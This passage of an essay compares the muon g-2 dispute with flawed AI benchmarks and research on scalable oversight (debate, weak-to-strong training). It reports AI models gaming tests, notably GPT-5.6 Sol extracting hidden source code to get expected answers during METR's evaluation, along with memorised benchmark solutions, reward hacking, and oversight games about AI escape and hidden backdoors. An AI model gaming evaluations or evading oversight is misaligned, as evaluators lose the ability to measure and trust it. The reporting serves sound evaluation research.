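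which is about 0.00116592. Undiscovered particles could contribute to it too. If the measured value differed from the one physicists calculate from the Standard Model, their theory of the known particles, the difference might therefore be a sign of new ones.

Hertzog and Hoferichter (2026), in *The anomalous magnetic moment of the muon*, describe the latest measurement, made at Fermilab, near Chicago. Muons circled in a magnetic ring at almost the speed of light. If *g* were exactly 2, each muon's magnet would keep the same angle to its direction of travel. Because *g* is a little larger, the magnet gains about 12 degrees on every lap. When a muon decays it gives off a positron, and the most energetic positrons tend to fly off in the direction the magnet was pointing. Detectors inside the ring therefore recorded the number of energetic positrons rising and falling as the magnets turned. The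 frequency is

*ω* = *a* × (*q*/*m*) × *B*,

where *q* and *m* are the muon's charge and mass and *B* is the strength of the magnetic field. The physicists measured the frequency from more than 300 billion positrons, and the field from the behaviour of protons placed in it. To interpret these measurements they relied on electromagnetism and relativity. They did not need to know how quarks and gluons affect the muon, which turned out to be the disputed part of the prediction.

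### Where the prediction comes from

The prediction is a sum of several effects. These are the 2025 figures, in units of 10⁻¹¹:

| Effect | Contribution | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Electromagnetism | 116,584,718.8 | 0.2 |
| Weak force | 154.4 | 0.4 |
| Hadronic vacuum polarization | 7,045 | 61 |
| Light-by-light scattering | 115.5 | 9.9 |
| Total | 116,592,033 | 62 |

Almost all the uncertainty comes from hadronic vacuum polarization. A photon that the muon emits and reabsorbs can briefly turn into quarks and gluons, the particles that make up protons, and then back into a photon. Physicists calculate electromagnetic effects by adding smaller and smaller corrections, but this method fails for quarks and gluons at low energies because they interact too strongly.

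Physicists have two ways around the problem. One is to collide electrons with positrons and count how often the collisions produce particles made of quarks, mostly pairs of pions. A formula converts these counts into the effect on the muon. The other is lattice computation, in which supercomputers simulate quarks and gluons on a grid of points in space and time. Physicists repeat the simulation on finer grids and estimate what the answer would be if there were no gaps between the points.

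In 2020 an international group of theorists published an agreed prediction based on collision data, because lattice results were still too imprecise. Fermilab announced its first measurement the next year. It confirmed an earlier one from Brookhaven, and the average of the two was 4.2 standard deviations from the prediction. By 2025 both numbers had changed (uncertainties in brackets):

| | Predicted | Measured | Difference |
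|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 116,591,810 (43) | 116,592,061 (41) | 251 (59) |
| 2025 | 116,592,033 (62) | 116,592,071.5 (14.5) | 38 (63) |

The measured value rose by about 10 and the prediction by 223. About 200 of the prediction's increase came from estimating vacuum polarization with lattice computation instead of collision data. If theorists had kept their 2020 prediction, the 2025 measurement would have differed from it by more than five standard deviations, enough for particle physicists to claim a discovery.

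Nobody could tell from the 2021 gap alone whether the Standard Model, the measurement or the estimate of vacuum polarization was wrong, as Duhem would have pointed out. Stokes, Cotellucci and colleagues (2026), in *BMW/DMZ calculation of the hadronic vacuum polarisation for the muon magnetic moment*, recall that their lattice group was surprised in 2020 when its estimate came out well above the one from collisions and close to the value needed to match the muon measurement. Two other groups later confirmed the lattice estimate with different simulations.

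According to Hertzog and Hoferichter, theorists switched to the lattice estimate because the collision experiments disagreed. In 2023 physicists working with CMD-3, a detector in Novosibirsk, reported more pion pairs than earlier experiments had found. Their result differed from that of KLOE, an Italian experiment, by more than five standard deviations, and the theorists decided that they could no longer combine the collision data into a meaningful average. If they had instead adopted the lattice estimate because it agreed with Fermilab, that agreement would not have tested the Standard Model.

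This reason does not depend on the muon measurement. The theorists also left out a third estimate, based on the decay of the tau particle, because they did not trust the corrections it required. Including it would have brought the old prediction closer to Fermilab's value, so they don't seem to have chosen estimates only because they agreed with the measurement. Still, everyone knew by 2025 which estimate would remove the gap, and it is hard to be sure this had no influence.

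The prediction is also about four times less precise than the measurement, which makes the new agreement less impressive. Unknown particles could contribute about as much as the weak force does, and the prediction and measurement would still agree to within about two standard deviations.

### Hiding the answer from the people who calculate it

The Fermilab physicists had to apply many corrections. One was needed because the electric fields that kept the muons in the ring also slightly affected the muons' own magnets. Together the corrections moved the result by about four times its final uncertainty. A team that could see its result while making corrections could have stopped looking for more as soon as it liked the result.

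The physicists prevented this by blinding the analysis, which means hiding the result from the people working on it. One simple way is to have an outsider run the clock at a slightly wrong rate and keep the rate secret. The analysts can still see whether their data are consistent, but they can't tell whether the answer favours a particular theory. A very small change is enough, because the dispute in 2021 was over about two parts in a million. Unlike LIGO's blind injections, this hides only the exact value of a real signal.

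Fermilab's analysts did not learn the true frequencies until they had settled every correction and several separate teams had reached consistent results. Late in the final analysis, they discovered that the detectors responded slightly differently when two positrons arrived a few microseconds apart. They corrected for this before they saw the true frequencies, and also applied the correction to results they had already published, where blinding could no longer guard against bias.

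The lattice group had even more reason to hide its answer from itself, because Fermilab's measurement was already public when the group improved its calculation in 2024. According to Stokes and colleagues, the group's members multiplied all their vacuum polarization data by random numbers unknown to them, and removed these factors only after they had finished the analysis and nearly finished the paper. This kept them from adjusting the calculation to match Fermilab's result. It could not prevent an honest mistake in the simulation, just as blinding would not have fixed OPERA's loose cable. Other groups got similar answers using different methods, which is better protection against such a mistake.

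### Collision experiments that disagree

Nobody has found a fault like the loose cable that explains why the collision experiments disagree. Jegerlehner (2026), in *Lepton Magnetic Moments*, compares their estimates of how much pion pairs contribute to the muon's magnetism. In the same units as before, CMD-3's data give 5,260, with an uncertainty of 42, while the combined estimate from 2020 was 5,060, with an uncertainty of 34. Using CMD-3 alone would therefore close most of the gap between prediction and measurement that caused excitement in 2021. But SND, another detector at the same collider, gave a result close to the older estimate.

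The experiments may have corrected differently for the extra photons that electrons, positrons and pions emit during a collision. Many calculations of these emissions treated the pion as a point, although it has a size and an internal structure. The CMD-3 team noticed that such a calculation did not match the directions in which their pions flew off, and theorists fixed the mismatch by taking the pion's structure into account. This had no direct effect on the total number of pions at CMD-3, but similar corrections, which physicists are still working out, might matter more at KLOE and some of the other experiments.

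Jegerlehner proposes another explanation. In collisions, a photon can mix with a short-lived particle called the rho, and he argues that physicists should remove this effect from the data before using them in the muon prediction. He calculates that this correction would account for much of the difference between collision data and lattice results. But it would not explain why two detectors at the same collider disagree, and he admits that nobody can yet explain the conflicts between the experiments.

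New data have not settled the matter either. Hertzog and Hoferichter report preliminary results from two of the older experiments. BABAR, in California, has analysed previously unused data and got almost the same result as before, while new results from SND have moved closer to CMD-3's. The KLOE physicists are now analysing a large amount of unused data.

Meanwhile the calculations have improved. Boccaletti, Borsanyi and colleagues (2024), in *Hybrid calculation of hadronic vacuum polarization in muon g-2 to 0.48%*, use lattice computation for most of the effect and collision data only for the lowest energies, where the lattice is least precise and the experiments agree. Davies, Kronfeld and colleagues (2024), in *Utility of a hybrid approach to the hadronic vacuum polarisation contribution*, note that physicists can check this method by moving the boundary between the two parts, which should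 leave the total unchanged. The hybrid prediction is within half a standard deviation of the measurement. When it appeared in *Nature* in April 2026, the Jülich research centre, whose supercomputers did much of the work, announced in *Verhalten im Einklang mit Standardmodell* (2026) that the muon showed no sign of unknown physics.

Better calculations have also made the conflict with the older collision data harder to dismiss. The 2025 prediction still used collision data for a small, secondary part of vacuum polarization. Beltran, Conigli and colleagues (2026), in *Higher-order hadronic vacuum polarization contribution to the muon g-2 from lattice QCD*, calculated that part on a lattice too. Their result differs by 4.6 standard deviations from estimates based on collision data that exclude CMD-3.

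The Brookhaven and Fermilab measurements agree, so the strength of the muon's magnetism is well established. Whether it fits the Standard Model depends on the estimate of vacuum polarization, and the experiments behind that estimate contradict one another. The lattice results are good evidence that the older collision data are wrong, but they assume that the Standard Model, the theory under test, describes quarks and gluons correctly. Their agreement therefore shows what the theory implies, not how real pions behave. If KLOE's count survives its new analysis, physicists will have to explain why real collisions produce fewer pions than the theory seems to require.

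MUonE, an experiment physicists hope to run at CERN, could help by estimating vacuum polarization without a lattice calculation or a count of pions. They would scatter muons off electrons and measure how much quarks and gluons alter the force between the muons and electrons. They planned a test run for 2025 and expect to prepare the full proposal during CERN's next long shutdown.

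## AI benchmarks: tests whose answer keys were wrong

When a prediction and a measurement disagree, as they did for the muon, either may be wrong. The same is true when an AI system's answer disagrees with the answer key of a benchmark, a standard test for comparing AI systems. In 2026, organisations that publish or use some of the best-known benchmarks checked the keys and found errors in a large share of the tasks.

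A benchmark consists of tasks, an answer key or automatic checker, a scoring rule, and the software through which the AI model acts, often called a harness. For example, the research organisation Epoch AI runs a test of several hundred very hard mathematics problems, which it explains in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*. The model can reason at length and run short programs, and it submits its answer as code. A correct answer earns one point and anything else earns nothing. Once the model has used 660,000 tokens (words or parts of words), the harness makes it answer.

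Anyone who treats a FrontierMath score as a measure of mathematical ability is assuming that the answer key is correct, that models can't reach the answers by guessing or remembering them, that the token limit is high enough, and that the problems are a fair sample of mathematics. Psychologists use the term "construct validity" for whether a test measures what it claims to measure. People also have to create a benchmark's ground truth, and the mathematicians who write the FrontierMath answers make mistakes.

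### Repairs that failed the wrong test

SWE-bench tests whether a model can repair real software. Each problem pairs a bug report from one of 12 open-source projects with the repair that programmers made. The model gets the report and the old code but not the tests that will check its work. Some of those tests fail on the old code and should pass after a correct repair, and others check that nothing else has broken. In 2024, OpenAI had three engineers review each of 1,699 problems and kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified.

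In the six months to early 2026, the best score on SWE-bench Verified rose only from 74.9 to 80.9 per cent. OpenAI wanted to know whether the models or the problems were to blame for the remaining failures (*Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*, 2026). It had at least six engineers examine each of the 138 problems that its model o3 had not consistently solved in 64 attempts. They found serious flaws in 59.4 per cent of these problems.

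Most of these tests required something the problem description didn't mention. In one case the tests checked for a function called "get_annotation", so a correct repair that used another name failed. In another, programmers had fixed three faults at once, and the tests checked all three even though the description mentioned only one.

The flawed problems number about 82, or 16.4 per cent of the full set. If all of them were impossible, a perfect programmer who had never seen the tests would score 83.6 per cent, so the best models were already close to the limit. As with OPERA's cable, people looked for a fault where the result had disappointed them, so the audit may also have missed tests that accept bad repairs. Those tests would mostly be among the problems that o3 passed, which the engineers did not examine.

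OpenAI also found that models had seen some of the answers. It became suspicious when GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that the company had judged almost impossible. One required a parameter that the description did not ask for, and the model's written reasoning included the fact that a later version of the software had introduced it. Chadwick had similar evidence in Vienna, where the counters reported seeing flashes when the alpha particles were cut off. In both cases, the ability being tested could not have produced the result, so the result must have had another cause.

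To find out how often models had memorized the problems, OpenAI used another model to prompt GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about each one. All three reproduced details of some problem descriptions or repairs, sometimes word for word. A model that has memorized the original repair can pass even an unfair test, so near the top of the scale a higher score may reflect better memory rather than better programming.

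OpenAI recommended that developers switch to a newer test, SWE-bench Pro, and then audited it as well. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automatic filter flagged 286 of the test's 731 public tasks. AI agents investigated the flagged tasks by running the tests and reading the surrounding code, and a researcher then made the final decision, judging 200 tasks broken, or 27.4 per cent of the public tasks. Five engineers also reviewed each flagged task, and judged 249 broken, or 34.1 per cent. OpenAI settled on an estimate of about 30 per cent and withdrew its recommendation.

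The best model had already scored 80.3 per cent on SWE-bench Pro. If 30 per cent of the tasks had been impossible, no model could have scored above 70, so models must have passed some of the broken ones. Some of the broken tasks had tests so lax that an incomplete repair could pass. The engineers chose this as the main fault in 9.4 per cent of all tasks, and the AI agents in only 4.1 per cent. Copying may also have raised scores. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, Artificial Analysis had already dropped the test from its rankings because some models found the solutions in the projects' own histories.

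### Correcting a mathematics test

In May 2026 Epoch AI announced in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the benchmark's problems, and that people would check them. A month later it had corrected 135 of the original 350 problems and removed 12, which together made up 42 per cent.

A mathematician can check a disputed answer by working through the problem, regardless of who or what raised the doubt, so using AI models to help correct a test of AI models need not be circular. It would have been circular if Epoch AI had changed the key wherever a strong model disagreed with it, because scores would have gone up automatically. Disputes over the coding tests were harder to settle, because engineers had to judge whether a programmer could reasonably have guessed an unstated requirement.

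Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, which relays Epoch AI's announcement, reports that scores rose while the ranking of models stayed broadly the same. We might expect this, since every model that solves a problem loses a point if the answer key is wrong. Better models solve more of these problems and so lose more points, which makes the models look closer together than they are.

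Epoch AI keeps nearly all of FrontierMath's problems private to stop models learning the answers, so outsiders cannot check the answer key. OpenAI, which funded the benchmark, has exclusive access to some of the problems. Outsiders can inspect SWE-bench's public tasks, but developers can also train models on them. Releasing a benchmark's answers weakens the test, whereas LIGO could release its data to critics without making later detections less trustworthy.

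### One model, two scores

Even when the answer key is correct, a model's score depends on the harness. ARC-AGI-3 is a collection of simple puzzle games without instructions, so a player has to work out the rules and the goal by trial and error. The ARC Prize Foundation scores models partly by how few moves they need, compared with a baseline from tests on about 500 members of the public.

The standard harness for ARC-AGI-3 gives every model the same plain interface. OpenAI noticed that it discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, keeping only a record of moves and brief notes. In long games, it also dropped the oldest parts of that record. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes how OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old material instead of deleting it. On the public games, GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 13.3 to 38.3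 per cent.

OpenAI has an interest in higher scores, but ARC Prize found an even larger difference between harnesses with OpenAI's next model. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a best score of 62.7 per cent with the standard harness and 99.9 per cent with one that uses OpenAI's memory features. With the second harness, the model scored 96.7 per cent even with extended reasoning turned off.

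ARC Prize treats the two scores as measures of different things. The standard harness compares models on equal terms, and the foundation thinks a truly general intelligence should succeed with it. The other harness tests the model under conditions closer to those in which people use it. It also seems fairer for comparing the model with humans, since the people who set the baseline could remember their thinking from one move to the next. Either score is usable if readers know which one they have, but many did not. TNW admits in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that it had itself set Astra's 99.9 per cent beside the 7.8 per cent that Sol scored with the standard harness.

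### How METR turns tasks into hours

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures a model's ability by its 50 per cent time horizon. This is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person takes, that the model should complete half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the tasks are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR pays professionals to attempt each task and uses the geometric mean time of the successful attempts as its length. When it has no reliable timing, it estimates the length.

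Each model then attempts each task several times. METR assumes that its chance of success, *p*, falls with the human time, *t*, along a particular curve:

*p* = 1/(1 + (*t*/*h*)ᵝ).

A computer finds the values of *h* and *β* that make the observed successes and failures most probable. When *t* equals *h*, the formula gives a probability of one half, so *h* is the time horizon. *β* measures how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If *h* is 12 hours and *β* is 0.6, roughly the values fitted for Claude Opus 4.6, the model should succeed at 98 per cent of one-minute tasks, 80 per cent of 72-minute tasks, and 30 per cent of 48-hour tasks.

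The last figure is an extrapolation, because the suite had no tasks longer than 30 hours. In a note on its modelling assumptions, METR (2026) explained a mistake it had corrected on 3 March. Its program had penalised steep curves, and removing the penalty lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20 per cent. The note then tried other changes on Opus 4.6, which had the longest horizon at the time:

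| Change to the analysis | 50 per cent horizon |
|---|---|
| None | 11 h 59 min |
| Pretend the model passed every task under 15 minutes | about 9 h |
| Use only tasks that METR has kept private | 7 h 11 min |
| Adjust for errors in the human times | 7 h 38 min (very uncertain) |

Counting the model's failures on very easy tasks as successes shortens its horizon. A steep curve would make those failures almost impossible, so the fitted curve was flatter. With few long tasks to constrain it, the flatter curve stayed above one half up to longer task lengths. Without the easy failures, the curve can fall more steeply and reaches one half at a shorter task length.

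The human times are uncertain too. METR calculated that about 80 per cent of individual attempts take between a third and three times the task's true length, and that estimated times are less accurate. Most of these adjustments stay within METR's published margins of error, but only because the margins are so wide. METR considers the choice of tasks a larger source of uncertainty than any of these adjustments.

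### When the model cheats

In June 2026 the problem became much worse. Evaluating GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) found more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same kind of harness. By cheating it meant exploiting faults in the test or using methods that the task forbade. In one task, for instance, the model extracted hidden source code that showed the expected answer. METR looks for such behaviour with keyword searches and other AI models, and then has several people review the suspicious attempts. It worked out Sol's horizon in three ways:

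| Treatment of cheating | 50 per cent horizon | 95 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | over 270 hours | none given |

None of these treatments is neutral. Counting a cheat as a failure assumes that the model could not have done the task honestly, and counting it as a success assumes that it could, but nobody knows which is true. Leaving the attempts out avoids both assumptions, but it left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that matter most to the curve. METR didn't regard any of the three figures as a robust measurement. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* compares the test to a bathroom scale that shows 130 pounds when you are barefoot and over 3,000 when you wear boots.

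The astronomers of 1919 had a similar problem with their blurred Sobral plates, but they also had sharp plates from a second telescope. METR had to rely on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had supplied, and judged that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models. This is a reasonable guess, but it depends partly on figures from the company whose model METR was assessing.

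### Thermometers and benchmarks

Chang's account is about thermometers, and applying it to AI tests is not his idea, but the two cases are closely alike in places. People used imperfect tests to develop better models, then used those models to find mistakes in the tests, which is a form of epistemic iteration. The corrections also preserved most of what people had learned from the old standard, as the FrontierMath rankings show.

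In January 2026, METR described doing something like Regnault's test by moving its tasks from one harness to another, which should not matter (METR 2026). On the old set of tasks, the estimates for five models changed by up to about a third. On a revised set, the estimates for three models hardly changed. This agreement is rough by a physicist's standards, but far better than the agreement between the two ARC-AGI-3 harnesses.

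Revising the tasks had a larger effect. METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and changed 53, partly because some of the old ones were confusing, easy to cheat on or wrongly scored. GPT-5's time horizon rose by 55 per cent, while that of one version of GPT-4 fell by 57 per cent. METR accepted that it was now estimating a slightly different quantity. Thermometer makers faced a similar problem when they changed from mercury to air, but the two kinds of thermometer differed by only a few degrees between the fixed points.

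Regnault assumed that a real property can't have two values at once in the same situation, but the length of task a model can manage seems to have many. In a note on the measure's limitations, one of its creators reports horizons 40 to 100 times shorter when models have to use a computer by looking at the screen, which METR (2026) attributes partly to poor perception. He also mentions a test based on freelance programming jobs, whose prices should roughly reflect the hours they take. Price didn't correlate with how often a model succeeded, and he doesn't know why.

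In November 2026, Naam argued in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that models manage much shorter tasks in real research at OpenAI and Google than METR's benchmark suggests, and that the gap is growing. METR's calculations may still be right, because its tasks come with clear instructions and automatic checks, and METR itself says that real work is messier. But if success depends so much on the kind of work, people can't use a single number of hours to judge how long a project they can hand to a model.

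METR's case for the trend is stronger. If horizons have grown from seconds to hours, errors of a factor of two in each estimate barely change the growth rate, provided that the errors don't grow over time. METR also found similar exponential growth in other kinds of task, though from very different starting points. This is closer to what people learned from thermoscopes, which could show that one thing was hotter than another but not by how much. AI tests can often show that one model is much better than another, or that models are improving, long before anyone agrees on a scale.

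Thermometer makers had a further advantage, because publishing the melting point of ice or the steam point did not make either less reliable. Developers can train a model on any task that a computer can mark, so using a benchmark may make it a worse measure of ability. A stored model does not change, and METR could in principle test it again years later, but the next model may have learned from the test.

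METR has tried to get round this with harder tasks. Its latest results were published on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that the update includes much longer tasks and some that require judgement. In one of these, METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems. It had no answer key, so its own researchers scored the designs and found none useful.

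## Judging AI answers when no answer key exists

METR's researchers had to rely on their own judgement when they scored the tests that AI models had designed. Supervisors often have to do the same, because much of the work people want from AI systems has no answer key.

Sometimes the task is beyond the judge's skill. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, an essay on using AI systems to study how to make AI systems behave as intended, Carlsmith imagines a large team of online gig workers trying to evaluate new string theory research. He doubts they would get far, even if they split the work into small pieces and heard AI systems argue about it. Sometimes the outcome comes too late, as when someone has to choose a business strategy before finding out whether it makes money. Other questions are conceptual, such as whether a philosophical argument is sound or whether a plan for controlling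 future AI systems overlooks some danger. People can think and argue about these questions, but they have no answer to check their conclusions against.

A competent judge may also have too much to read. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, expect AI to produce more than reviewers can check long before its output becomes too difficult for experts to understand. They quote an OpenAI researcher who says he barely looks at raw code any more.

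### Two experts or one

In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate as a method of scalable oversight. Two equally capable AI systems argue for different answers, a weaker judge decides which is right, and developers train the systems to win. If lying is harder than refuting a lie, defending the truth should be the best way to win.

Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, tried this with people in the role of the AI systems, most of them from New York University's debate team. They used hard questions about science-fiction stories, each with one right and one wrong answer. The debaters could read the story but the judge could not. A debate went as follows:

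1. The judge read the question and said how probable she thought each answer was.
2. Both debaters wrote opening statements without seeing each other's. Each could write 750 characters, including up to 250 quoted from the story, and the software marked the quotations as genuine.
3. The judge commented and revised her probabilities. She could then stop, or pay a small penalty for another round.

Her score was

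log₂ *p* − 0.05*t*,

where *p* was her final probability for the right answer and *t* was the number of times she had continued. If she stopped at 90 per cent after two extra rounds, she scored about −0.25. If she had given the right answer only 10 per cent, she lost more than three points. Judges therefore had a reason to report what they really believed, and not to go on until they had seen the whole story in quotations.

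Michael and colleagues compared debate with consultancy, in which the judge questions a single expert who has an even chance of defending the wrong answer. They meant consultancy to represent the worst case of training AI systems on human approval, in which people can't tell true answers from false ones and so reward whatever sounds true.

Judges were right 84 per cent of the time after debates and 74 per cent after consultancies, although the debates were about a third shorter. When judges were wrong, the expert had obscured the relevant evidence in 52 per cent of consultancies, and the honest debater had missed something useful in 46 per cent of debates. The researchers expected greater skill to make the first problem worse and the second less common. But they found no difference between the two methods when GPT-4 replaced the experts, perhaps because it was not yet good enough at arguing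 or deceiving. The comparison was also not perfectly controlled, because they had added consultancy partway through the study.

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* supports the prediction about skill. This 2024 study used language models as the experts and made them more persuasive, for example by having them write several arguments and keeping the most promising. Judges became more accurate as debaters became more persuasive, but less accurate as consultants did. With stronger judges, accuracy after debate reached 75.6 per cent, compared with 92.5 per cent for an expert judge. The result is encouraging because developers can measure how often a debater wins without knowing the right answers, although the researchers needed those answers to find that judges' accuracy rose with debaters' win rates.

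Consultancy is also easy to beat, since half the consultants are arguing for something false. Kenton, Goodman and Shah (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, also compared debate with judges who answered without help. Debate beat consultancy on every task when the researchers assigned the consultant's side at random. It beat unaided judges when the debaters could read a text that the judge couldn't. Results against unaided judges were mixed in mathematics, coding and logic, where the judge was weaker than the debaters but had all the relevant information. These mixed results are worrying because future supervisors may also have all the relevant information and still be unable to follow the reasoning.

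### A weak teacher

Another approach is to let a weak supervisor teach a strong model and hope that the model does not copy the supervisor's mistakes. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023) tested this by training GPT-4 on a GPT-2-level model's labels, some of which were wrong. The researchers then tested GPT-4 on questions with known answers. They also trained GPT-4 on correct labels to see how well it could have done.

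The usual measure is the performance gap recovered, which the textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) explains in terms of three test scores:

PGR = (strong model with weak labels − weak model) / (strong model with correct labels − weak model).

Suppose the weak model scores 60 per cent, GPT-4 scores 75 after training on the weak model's labels, and GPT-4 scores 90 after training on correct ones. GPT-4 has then recovered 15 of a possible 30 points, so the PGR is 0.5. If it had copied the weak model exactly, the PGR would be 0.

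On language tasks GPT-4 typically recovered about half the gap, and it recovered nearly 80 per cent when the researchers changed the training to encourage confident predictions. According to *The Superalignment of Superhuman Intelligence with Large Language Models* (2024), the resulting model was somewhere between GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. The method did much worse at predicting which chatbot answers people would prefer, and the researchers called their techniques "proofs-of-concept". It is unclear how well a small model stands in for a human supervisor, since people's mistakes may be easier for a strong model to learn and repeat than a small model's.

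### Larger gaps and newer models

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, asked how oversight fares as the gap in ability grows. They had language models play four games in which a guard tries to stop an opponent from deceiving it or escaping. They rated the players with the Elo system from chess, in which the guard's chance of winning is

1/(1 + 10^((*H* − *G*)/400)),

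where *G* is the guard's rating and *H* the opponent's. A guard with an equal rating wins half the time, and one who is 400 points behind wins one game in eleven. Players had separate ratings for each game and for general ability, because being more capable in general did not help equally in every game. In debate, more capable judges did better but more capable debaters hardly did.

Engels and colleagues then considered a chain in which a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then oversees the next. Every step has to succeed, so two steps with an 80 per cent chance each have only a 64 per cent chance together. They estimated how often such oversight would work against a system 400 points above the first overseer in general ability:

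| Game | The guard's task | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Pick the right side | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Find the hidden killer among the players | 13.5% |
| Backdoor code | Spot a fault that someone has hidden in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI system from escaping in a simulation | 9.4% |

The chances were lower still for stronger systems. The percentages come from simple games, so they are weak evidence about real laboratories. The figure for debate also depends on the two debaters opposing each other, but capable systems might cooperate to deceive the judge.

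Experiments with human judges have been more encouraging. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people judged claims about COVID-19. Their accuracy rose from 63.2 to 70.1 per cent after debate and fell from 61.4 to 60.0 per cent after consultancy, in which they heard a single adviser. Accuracy fell by 7.5 points after consultancy among people who already held mainstream views, so hearing one persuasive adviser can leave people less accurate than hearing none.

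In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) recruited 507 people to judge claims about unfamiliar technologies, with Claude Opus 4.5 arguing both sides. They arranged for about half the judges to start with a mistaken belief about the topic. Debate raised accuracy from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent, while consultancy left it near 50. Guessing would be right half the time, so some of the gain from debate may have come from people who gave up a mistaken belief and guessed. The researchers also claim that the benefit carried over to related questions, where accuracy rose from 50.6 to 58.4 per cent, but this rise was not statistically significant in their own test.

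Debate helped AI judges less. It raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from about 85 to 90 per cent, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from about 85 to 79 per cent, a drop that could be due to chance. When similar judges discussed a question in a group, those in the minority gave in to the majority more often when they were right than when they were wrong. In mixed panels, they gave in more often when they were wrong.

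Researchers have also begun to use debate for training. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), one player proposes a solution, another criticises it, the first replies, and a judge decides. Carro and colleagues describe this as the first evidence that debate training reduces reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score without doing what the score is meant to measure. They also cite a study in which debaters with a weaker AI judge improved at mathematics but learned to exploit the judge's mistakes. The benefit may depend on the debaters' knowledge. Carro and colleagues report that in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), debate helped only when the debaters were better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones.

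### What a good score assumes

In all these experiments, the researchers knew the right answers. They needed those answers to calculate that judges were 84 per cent accurate and that GPT-4 had recovered half the performance gap. Michael and colleagues also showed judges the right answer after each debate to help them improve. Anyone who uses these methods on a question without a known answer has to assume that the methods work about as well there. This auxiliary assumption needs its own support, just as physicists needed some reason to think that their test pulses resembled gravitational waves.

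The assumption could fail because questions with agreed answers may be easier to judge than questions without them. Judges of the story debates also had quotations that both debaters had to accept, while judges of a dispute about the long-term risks of a research plan may have nothing similar.

Researchers can test the assumption in part. Carlsmith suggests keeping recent string theory results out of a model's training data, then asking physicists from other fields to reproduce them with the model's help. Researchers could also hide subtle mistakes in philosophical arguments and see whether debate helps people find them. Success would make the methods more credible on harder questions, but each test still requires someone who knows the answer.

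Another possibility is to rely on something weaker than a full answer key. Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision*, point out that a cardiologist may be able to rule out heart disease without knowing what is wrong with a patient. Suppose a multiple-choice question has *K* options and a specialist rules out one wrong option, chosen at random. If a model avoids the ruled-out option in a fraction *q* of questions, then its accuracy is about

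(*K* − 1)*q* − (*K* − 2).

With four options and *q* = 0.9, this gives an accuracy of 0.7. A model that is right 70 per cent of the time avoids the ruled-out option in all of those cases and in two-thirds of the cases where it is wrong, for a total of 90 per cent. The researchers would need nearly four times as many questions to estimate this accuracy as precisely as with a full key. The method also assumes that specialists are right about what they rule out and that one of the listed options is correct. Yin and colleagues confirmed that the method works on benchmarks with known answers.

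*Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) asks when a person can safely accept an argument she could not have produced. In one example, an AI system claims to have multiplied two large tables of numbers. The person can check the product with a random test that a wrong answer passes at most half the time. A wrong answer then has at most a 1/32 chance of passing five such tests. But more tests also give her more chances to make a mistake. If she carries out each test correctly 98 per cent of the time, she will carry out all five correctly only about 90 per cent of the time.

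For multiplication, algebra guarantees that a wrong answer fails at least half the tests. Zhang and colleagues assume such a guarantee, which must be established separately for each application. Plans for AI safety have no answer key, and nobody can yet say how often a flawed plan would survive a sceptical question, so the error rate of judging them this way is unknown.

These methods have probably had little effect so far on how companies supervise their best systems. Bodkin and colleagues found no documented case of a leading AI company using them in production. They propose that independent auditors ask the people responsible for a piece of AI research to explain it without AI assistance, and stop its development if they can't. This would show whether anyone understands the work, but people can understand research and still be wrong about it.

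### Two tests of AI researchers

Two studies from 2026 asked AI agents to do research, and they judged the results very differently. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) asked agents to reduce ten known faults in other models, including deception and giving in to a user's mistaken beliefs. Five agents worked on each fault for up to 48 hours. Each agent proposed a training method, trained the model for about half an hour, saw the resulting score and tried again.

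The score was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved. For example, a method that raised a model from 0.6 to 0.7 on a benchmark with a maximum of 1 scored 0.25. Each fault had three to five benchmarks, and the researchers combined the scores with a geometric mean, so a method that made no progress on one benchmark scored zero overall. The best methods improved the models on all ten faults, including on a benchmark the agents had never seen. When agents worked towards only one benchmark, the improvement did not carry over to others.

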